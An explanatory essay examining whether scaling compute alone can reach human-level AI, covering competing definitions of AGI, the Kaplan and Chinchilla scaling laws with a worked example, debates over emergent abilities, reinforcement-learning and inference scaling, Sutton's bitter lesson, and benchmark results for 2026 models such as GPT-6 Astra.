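# Whether scaling alone reaches human-level AI, and how frontier developers state their risk strategies

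## What "human-level AI" and "scaling alone" mean

Human-level AI, which most of the field calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Over the past decade, AI companies have moved towards it mainly by applying far more computing power and data to a fairly small family of methods. Researchers disagree about whether further increases will be enough and, if so, how soon human-level AI might arrive. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have published plans for managing the dangers.

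The dispute over scaling affects developers' risk strategies because a company prepares for the abilities it expects. A company that expects slow growth can work out its safeguards as each new model appears, but one that expects human-level AI in two years has to start now, for systems nobody has seen. In its Charter, a statement of principles published in 2018, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". That forecast depends on what a person thinks scaling can do and what they count as AGI.

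A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Frameworks usually rely heavily on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards or further review. In September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, a first for the company. According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), this means the model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests and kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. Developers use it to try to show that their safeguards are good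 enough.

### How developers train and run a model

A large language model is a neural network, a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds it text (and often images, sound and video) in small pieces, and the network predicts each piece from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct pieces more probable. The network learns things like grammar and chemistry this way, without anyone entering them by hand, to the extent that they help with prediction. Engineers count the individual additions and multiplications in the calculation, called floating-point operations (FLOP), and refer to the total as compute.

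A pretrained network can continue text well but is bad at following requests. Later training stages fix that, and the one that matters most for the scaling dispute is reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task many times, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that must pass certain tests, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Models trained heavily this way tend to write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. The whole training process takes an enormous amount of hardware. Axios reported that OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics chips at a site in Texas to train Astra, in its largest training run up to then.

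When training ends, a model's weights normally stop changing. Compute is then used to answer questions, and a developer can use more of this inference compute by letting the model reason for longer. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports that Astra scored 17.5% at the "low" reasoning setting, 38.6% at "medium" and 62.7% at "max", though it scored 35.2% at "none". But the maximum setting cost less overall than the low one, about $26,000 against $38,000, presumably because the model chose its moves more carefully and so needed fewer.

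Most serious uses also run the model inside a harness, or scaffold, which is ordinary software that passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser, returns the results to the model and stores notes. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so how well it does on a long task depends a good deal on what the harness keeps.

### What counts as human-level

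The term AGI still has no agreed meaning. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026).

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that economic value depends on wages, regulation and whatever a society chooses to reward. That seems right, and it means the threshold for AGI can change even if the AI doesn't. A lot of money also used to depend on the term, because under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, a declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board would have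 ended Microsoft's rights to later technology. A revision in April 2026 replaced that trigger with fixed dates, according to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an essay on the Chinese technology site Huxiu.

"Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, rates systems on a scale by how many kinds of task they can do and how well they do them. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the levels: "Emerging", about as good as an unskilled person; "Competent", at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks; "Expert", at the 90th; "Virtuoso", at the 99th; and "Superhuman", better than everyone. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines AGI as the Competent level, but describes that level as roughly that of the median human. These standards differ considerably for skilled work, since the median radiologist can read an X-ray and the median adult cannot.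 As Benjamin Todd remarks in *Do we already have AGI?*, nobody hires randomly selected humans for most jobs.

Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, now propose profiling a system across ten cognitive faculties, from perception and attention to social cognition. They would compare its performance on each faculty with that of a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each one.

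DeepMind's founders do not agree on a definition either. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg separates "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which can also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, uses "AGI" only for something closer to Legg's full version. In an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, he asked for "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all", including the ability to produce a theory on the level of general relativity and a new genre of art, and then added the physical skill of an elite athlete. Kantrowitz suggested that this would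 already be superintelligence. Hassabis disagreed because individual people have done such things. But no individual has done all of them, so a machine that could would exceed any person who has ever lived.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, avoids the term "AGI" because he finds it too close to science fiction. He speaks instead of "powerful AI", or "a country of geniuses in a datacentre", which describes many copies of a system with expert ability. His description concerns what such systems could get done, especially in research, more than whether they resemble a human mind.

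*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most exact definition, an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It explicitly excludes a "superhuman aggregate" of many people's skills, so an AI need not match both Einstein and Picasso. The paper scores AI on ten abilities, each weighted at 10%, taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists based on over a century of research on human test results. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

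Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions could count as generally intelligent, however well it scored elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. The total is the number people quote, but it is a poor guide on its own. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, would rather drop the concept of general intelligence, arguing that humans are not truly general.

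### One model, several verdicts

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" just before closing the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia and a business partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The consultancy Forrester agreed in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), using a looser definition it had published 13 months earlier.

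The evidence leans against them under the definition in OpenAI's own Charter. Astra can work alone on tasks of about 12 hours with a 50% success rate. At 80% reliability, the task length drops to 70 minutes, as Huxiu notes, and few employers would call that outperforming their staff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. OpenAI launched the model without results on one of its own benchmarks of economic work, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* noted, so there is less evidence on this definition than there should be.

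Legg's definition of minimal AGI depends on performance on everyday tasks. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that there must be "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". If Walsh is right, Astra probably isn't minimal AGI. It could in principle still be Competent AGI, because that level requires success on only most tasks. Astra does not meet Hassabis's standard, since he is still waiting for AGI according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026).

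ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra comes closest to meeting this definition. With a harness built around OpenAI's memory features, it scored up to 99.9% on ARC Prize's games and used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's *Results* show that models from Google and Anthropic had also passed 97% by November. ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed goals.

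### Three readings of "scaling alone"

Brockman and Walsh could accept the same test results and still disagree about Astra. The phrase "scaling alone" can lead to similar disagreements because it covers at least three claims.

The claim that scaling alone reaches human-level AI can mean narrowly that larger pretraining runs are enough, or broadly that more compute of every kind is enough, with today's methods and gradual refinements. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, uses something like the broad version, counting pretraining, RL, inference compute and agent scaffolding as four drivers of progress and calling agents "the next stage of scaling".

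The indirect reading is that scaled systems will do the research that supplies whatever today's methods lack. This requires what Hendrycks and colleagues call "Recursive AI", a system that could carry out the entire cycle of AI research and development without human input. They add that it might come before or after AGI. The narrow reading implies the broad one, but the indirect reading can be true even if both are false. Someone who holds the indirect reading would expect a missing idea only to delay human-level AI.

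Reasoning trained by RL is hard to classify using these boundaries. There is a decent argument that it was a new idea, because pretraining adjusts a model towards what people wrote, while RL adjusts it towards answers that score well, and a larger pretraining run is still pretraining. A person who said in 2020 that bigger pretraining runs would suffice should not get credit for predicting it. But the ingredients are old. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by RL well before reasoning language models existed, and Todd finds that RL has kept producing gains as developers do more of it.

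Both arguments hold, but for different dates. "Today's methods" include RL-trained reasoning in late 2026 but did not in 2020. The broad reading is worth testing only if "today" is fixed to a date, such as the end of 2026. Otherwise its defenders can count each new invention among today's methods once it works, and no result could disprove the claim.

An agent with an external memory store is harder to classify. Its weights stay frozen, and the harness saves notes or documents for the model to look up later. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds like this, in which a long context window or a search tool compensates for a missing ability to learn. They think a long context window will not be enough for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra likewise listed learning on the job among the core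 abilities that agents lacked in early 2026, and doubted that a better scaffold would supply it.

Burnell and colleagues are less strict and would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often cannot separate the parts of a commercial product and because the brain has modules too. They admit it is awkward that, by this standard, a model becomes more intelligent when someone builds it a better harness, much as a person would when given a calculator.

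Astra's game scores depended heavily on the harness. ARC Prize's standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The other harness also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories. With that harness, the best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with no change in the weights. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports a similar jump with an earlier model.

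A memory store of this sort counts as one of today's methods because it is ordinary software around a frozen model, and developers already sell it. Continual learning in the strict sense, where experience after training makes lasting changes to the model itself, is not yet one of them. Hassabis told Kantrowitz in January 2026 that the technique "has not been cracked yet".

Suppose that in 2030 a system matches a well-educated adult on all ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list. Its makers pretrained it with ten times the compute of its predecessor, gave it far more RL, and added a routine, drafted largely by AI agents, that updates the weights each night using that day's experience. One researcher says that scaling was enough, because the routine is a small refinement and scaled-up models wrote it. Another says that scaling fell short until somebody found the missing idea. They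 agree on how the system works and that it is AGI, but disagree about how big an idea has to be to count as new and whether it matters who had it.

The same problem arises in real debates. Hassabis leans towards thinking that one or two more big innovations are needed, and he said in the same interview that scaling up "also involves innovation". A critic of the broad reading could accept the first statement, and a defender could accept the second. The narrow reading mostly avoids this problem because it comes with formulas. Scaling laws relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute, and researchers can check them against real training runs.

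## What scaling laws predict and what they leave out

Researchers find a scaling law by training many small models, measuring each one's error in predicting text, and fitting a curve to the results. They then extend the curve to predict the error of a larger model that costs too much to train more than once. They usually measure error as loss. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss at that point is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, and about 2.3 if it was 0.1. Developers quote the average loss over many tokens.

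### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early laws in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained networks with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (weights) on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law, with each doubling of a model's size cutting it by about 5%, provided the model had enough data. Data and compute gave similar curves, and some trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The design of the network made surprisingly little difference, and changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 barely affected the loss.

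Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much data. Developers accordingly built very large models. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

This turned out to be bad advice. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models at DeepMind and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. To check this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

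The earlier error came from ordinary details of how Kaplan's team ran its experiments. Developers gradually shrink the adjustments to a model's weights during training, and the best schedule depends on how long the run will last. The team used one fixed schedule and took some measurements partway through training, which made shorter training look worse than it was. Many of its models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the curve bends slightly as models grow. The law fitted its own data well but still misled people about how to build the next model.

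### The formula and a worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in one equation:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss after training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because nobody can be sure which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

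A second rule, C ≈ 6ND, gives the compute, C, needed to train a model with N parameters on D tokens. Kaplan and colleagues derived the 6 by counting operations. To process one token, the network uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations, for a total of six per parameter per token.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. These numbers give a size penalty of 0.083 and a data penalty of 0.163, which add to E for a loss of 1.94. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times the data, would take a hundred times the compute. Its size penalty would be 0.038 and its data penalty 0.086, for a loss of 1.81. The part of the loss that scaling can remove would halve, from 0.247 to 0.124. Another hundredfold increase in compute would halve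 it again, to 0.062.

At a loss of 1.94, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%, taking the geometric average, and at 1.81 about 16%. A perfect predictor would manage about 18%. Using a hundred times the compute therefore adds about two percentage points. That gain could be very valuable if it included the ability to write working software, but the formula doesn't predict whether it would.

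The published constants were also wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart, fitted the equation again and got noticeably different values. Hoffmann's team had rounded the exponents too coarsely, and their fitting software had stopped before it reached the best answer, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. Margins of error as narrow as those reported would have required some 600,000 training runs. The original constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The corrected constants give about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods.

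| Constants from | E | Loss at 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Loss at ten times each | Reducible part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 1.94 | 1.81 | 0.247, falling to 0.124 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 1.97 | 1.89 | 0.157, falling to 0.069 |

With the corrected constants, a hundredfold increase in compute removes 56% of the reducible loss instead of half. The change in E, the floor on loss, matters more. The two estimates of E differ by about 0.13, which is as much as the original formula predicts loss will fall with a hundredfold increase in compute. So the law predicts the next training run's loss reasonably well, but it gives a poor estimate of how much further loss can fall.

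Developers also no longer follow the 20-token rule closely. The rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a company with many users also pays every time the model answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train a smaller model on far more text than the rule's ratio because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

### From loss to ability

Loss doesn't directly measure the skills people want from a model. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which a particular skill seemed to appear suddenly while loss fell smoothly. The paper defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached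 about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then improved sharply. For LaMDA, a Google model family, the jump came at about 10²³ FLOP.

The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the cause was its design, which reads text in one direction, and suggested trying a model that reads in both. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a one-directional design, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. It would have been wrong to conclude from GPT-3's flat results that the task required a new idea.

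Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps mostly come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has five digits and earns a point only if all five are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and errors are independent, its average score is p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

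Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of marking each answer right or wrong, the jumps disappeared. When they kept the all-or-nothing scoring but set many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

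The choice of metric explains the reported jumps in arithmetic well, but probably not every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two large exam-style tests stayed flat until pretraining loss fell below a certain point, and then rose, even under continuous measures such as the probability the model gave to the correct choice. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric accounts for some reported jumps but not others, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores and inside networks during a single training run.

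Which side is right matters less for forecasting than one might think. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that loss on six of their emergent tasks improved while the scores were flat, but this did not let them predict where the scores would jump. All-or-nothing scoring is also often the fair way to judge useful work. If one mistake ruins a 20-step job, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 36% of such jobs. At 99% it finishes 82%, so the customer sees a jump even if per-step accuracy improved smoothly.

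Researchers have since tried to predict task scores. The standard method estimates the loss from compute, then converts the loss to a score using an S-shaped curve that starts at chance and levels off near the top. This can work very well for small models. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) covers models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, some trained on repeated text and some on paraphrases. On each task, all the models fell on a single curve relating loss to accuracy, regardless of how they had reached that loss.

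Predictions get worse outside such controlled conditions. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticises the assumption that one average loss is enough to predict performance on every task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes laws for task scores as much noisier than laws for loss, partly because later training can change a model's scores a lot without changing its pretraining compute. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tests substitutes for the average loss on predictions about 18 times beyond the compute used for fitting. It also cites a simple law that predicts accuracy directly from compute, but only for tasks on which models already beat chance. That law therefore leaves out the tasks most relevant to human-level AI, which models cannot yet do at all.

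### Scaling inference and reinforcement learning

Kaplan's and Hoffmann's scaling laws cover only pretraining. In its broad sense, "scaling alone" also includes increasing the compute used for reinforcement learning and for answering questions, but the evidence for both is newer and more limited.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared the gains from more inference compute with those from more reinforcement learning (RL) compute. He used charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1, showing the model's scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. With about 100 times more inference compute, the score rose from roughly 20% to 80%, which Ord takes as typical of reasoning models. With 100 times more RL compute, it rose only from about 33% to 66%.

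Ord reads the RL slope as half the inference slope, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute, or 10,000 times as much instead of 100 times. The exact number depends on the shape of the curve. If scores rose by the same amount with each tenfold increase, the RL chart would imply about 4,000 times. An S-shaped curve is more realistic because scores cannot exceed 100%. On that curve, going from 33% to 66% covers half the distance from 20% to 80%, which gives almost exactly Ord's figure of 10,000.

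Ord concludes that developers got their early gains from reinforcement learning (RL) cheaply because they started from a very low base, and that further increases of this size will soon be impractical. Most later progress from RL would then have to come from longer reasoning. Developers pay for training once, but they pay for long reasoning every time someone uses the model.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but doubts the figure of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, there were few data points, and better algorithms can make the RL curve steeper. The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability also falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed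 about 5 million tokens for the same score, at about a third of the cost. High inference costs may therefore be a burden mainly for those who want the newest abilities first.

Longer reasoning helps only up to a point. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compares 19 models and finds that accuracy rises with each multiplication of inference compute until a threshold, after which more compute adds little. Models reach that threshold early on school arithmetic and much later on competition problems. According to *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the size of problem a model can solve also grows as a power law in its parameter count. Reasoning time and pretraining are therefore only partly interchangeable.

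The most thorough study of RL scaling in language models used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-chip time. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models mainly on mathematics problems and fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

R is the share of problems the model solves after RL compute C, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. R_max is the ceiling R approaches as C grows. C_mid is the compute that produces half the possible gain, and s sets how steeply the curve climbs.

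In their longest run, they fitted this curve to the first 50,000 hours and correctly predicted the next 50,000. They found that the ceiling depends on the method. In one comparison, a small change to more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Many other popular tricks mainly changed how fast the model learned. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the smaller model's result using a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute.

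These results weaken Ord's number but not his general worry. If the slope depends on the recipe, two charts from 2024 cannot establish its value permanently. Epoch AI points out that Khatri's recipe has more than twice the slope of a common alternative, although at much smaller scale than o1. But a curve with a ceiling is in one way worse than a shallow straight line, because with a fixed model, method and set of problems, more RL compute eventually stops improving performance. Progress then requires a bigger model or a better method. The broad reading allows for both, as long as the better method is only a refinement.

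*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) links the returns from RL to pretraining. The study used chess because the researchers could control all the data and check every move. They pretrained models of up to a billion parameters on human games, then applied RL on puzzles. A model's pretraining loss predicted how well it did after a given amount of RL, and longer pretraining made the RL curve steeper. As the total training budget grew, the best split moved towards RL, whose share rose from 5% to 32% for a model of 20 million parameters. Longer pretraining was also linked to better returns from RL in a language model trained on mathematical text. These results complicate Ord's comparison, which treats the RL slope as fixed, because the slope seems to depend on the model that developers start from.

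Shen and colleagues also looked at whether RL teaches anything new. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced some wrong ones. When models got 16 attempts per puzzle instead of one, RL helped much less, and extra pretraining was often the better use of compute. In these experiments, RL seems to have improved the model's reliability more than it expanded what the model could do.

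*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that these curves give reliable predictions in mathematics up to about twice the compute used to fit them, with noisier results in coding and planning. Shen and colleagues warn that researchers cannot determine the performance ceiling from short runs. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind predicted results at up to 100 times the compute, but for small game-playing networks rather than language models. The raw game score was too uneven to predict, so they ranked trained agents against each other, as chess ratings do for players. Such a ranking shows which agent is better, but not what either can do. They argue against expecting scaling laws in every RL environment.

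### What a scaling law cannot establish about human-level AI

None of these curves shows what loss a model would need to reach to match a well-educated adult. Chinchilla's loss is an average over web pages, books, news and code, and its value depends partly on how the software divides text into tokens.

A model can also gain a rare but important skill with little change in its average loss. If some kind of reasoning matters for one token in 10,000, and mastering it cuts a model's loss on those tokens by 5, the average loss falls by 0.0005. The standard error on E in Besiroglu and colleagues' fit is 0.03, 60 times larger, so the scaling law would look the same whether or not the model gained that skill.

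The formula leaves out other abilities. It describes a model whose weights stop changing when training ends, and has no term for what the model learns later. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories under the definition of AGI described earlier, and a successor could in principle reach the lowest possible loss and still score zero.

A scaling law's fit also depends on the training conditions. Hoffmann and colleagues trained on mostly fresh text and warned that their results might not hold for models trained repeatedly on the same data. That could become a problem if developers run short of new text. A scaling law cannot provide a date for AGI either, because it predicts loss from a given amount of compute and does not forecast how much compute will be used.

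Scaling laws are not evidence that scaling will fail, either. Gains in ability may not diminish even when gains in loss do, and the Word in Context result shows that a skill can appear in a larger model after several smaller ones have failed to show it. But the narrow reading depends on a further premise, that a model will have every ability human-level AI requires at some loss developers can reach. Curves fitted to loss can't establish that premise, so its defenders have to argue for it on other grounds.

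## The argument that scaling is enough

Defenders of scaling argue mainly from its record. No single text contains the whole case, but the best-known versions rely on four premises:

1. AI systems have become more able as compute has grown, over many orders of magnitude.
2. General methods that use more compute have beaten methods built on human expertise.
3. No task has shown a lasting ceiling.
4. The remaining gap is small enough for further scaling to cross.

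Only the claim about the remaining gap concerns the future, so a person could accept the whole record and still reject the conclusion.

### Ability has risen with compute

The pseudonymous writer Gwern published *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than GPT-2, and its design was already two years old. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, but it could pick up a task such as unscrambling anagrams from a few examples in the prompt. Gwern concluded that many problems which seem to need clever algorithms go away when a simple network becomes very large and learns from enough varied data, and called this the "blessings of scale". Under the scaling hypothesis, intelligence in general also comes from simple learning algorithms applied to diverse experience, at a scale nobody had yet reached.

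Gwern also suggested that size should matter because large models and hard, varied data would push networks from shallow tricks towards general methods. A network that sees only a few thousand sums, for example, can do well by memorising them, since a table of answers takes up no more room than a procedure for addition. Text from the whole internet contains far too many sums to memorise, so a network that has learned to add will predict better than one that relies on a table, and training will favour it.

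In *Will scaling work?* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel presents the dispute as a debate between an invented Believer and Skeptic. The Believer points out that benchmark scores had improved consistently over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, some with a ten-thousandth of its compute. The Skeptic replies that the benchmarks mostly test memory. For example, MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam, includes a question about who was president when Bill Clinton was born. The Skeptic adds that even those scores seemed to be levelling off, since Google's Gemini Ultra had used an estimated five times GPT-4's compute and scored about the same.

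The Believer replies that Google had not caught up with OpenAI's algorithms. That is plausible, but it is a large concession, because if better algorithms can make up for five times the compute, then a model's ability depends on more than compute.

OpenAI's largest training run, which produced GPT-6 Astra, had similarly puzzling results in 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave Astra 61 on the firm's general index, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI's index ranked Astra first, with 166 points to Fable's 164 and Sol's 162. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* showed that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable in software engineering. Ability has clearly risen with compute over a millionfold increase, but from one model to the next the connection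 is much looser and depends on which abilities an index counts.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), who helped found reinforcement learning, described a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and eventually a more general method overtakes the program by using far more compute.

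The program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton's explanation is that the cost of computation falls exponentially, so methods that can use more of it keep improving, while methods that depend on expert knowledge do not. He names search and learning as two methods that seem to scale without limit.

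In 2026 the economics site Econlib published an objection that human insight has moved to a different part of the work. On this view, engineers may have stopped writing strategy into programs, but they still choose the network's design and training data, and people's ratings of its answers still shape its behaviour. More data alone, also on this view, would not have turned earlier designs into GPT-4. A reader, Brent Buckner, replied in the comments that a call for better learning algorithms does not refute Sutton, and that AI developers are trying to automate the search for them anyway.

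Buckner is right about Sutton. The bitter lesson is about which kind of idea succeeds, and a better general learning algorithm is the kind Sutton recommends. But this also means that the lesson can't show that the field already has all the ideas it needs. Sutton notes that the neural networks he cites for vision still use convolution, which builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image.

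"The Bitter Lesson" fits pretraining on human text rather badly. Sutton wants agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a model that learns to predict human writing absorbs much of what people have discovered. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is much closer to what he had in mind. The essay therefore supports scaling every kind of compute better than it supports just making pretraining runs larger.

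### The record in mathematics

Patel's Believer doubts that there is a hard limit ahead. Deep learning had already produced common sense and some early reasoning, and the Believer sees no reason why it should stop between mediocre and advanced reasoning. The Skeptic objected in 2023 that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning could raise a model's underlying abilities. Mathematics has since become the best place to look for a limit, because it is hard to fake a correct answer.

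Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 with more than 60 mathematicians, who wrote new problems because models were nearing the maximum score on older tests. The leading models solved under 2%. Fields Medalist Terence Tao guessed that the hardest problems might resist AI for several years. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them by condensing a few weeks of research into a question whose answer a computer can check. The best score was about 5%, and Epoch suggested on its website that some of the problems might resist AI for decades.

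AI models took 14 months to solve nearly all of the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems. An article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), lists later scores of 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.2% for Claude Fable 5 and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote that problem, said that previous models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but Astra's solution was close to his own.

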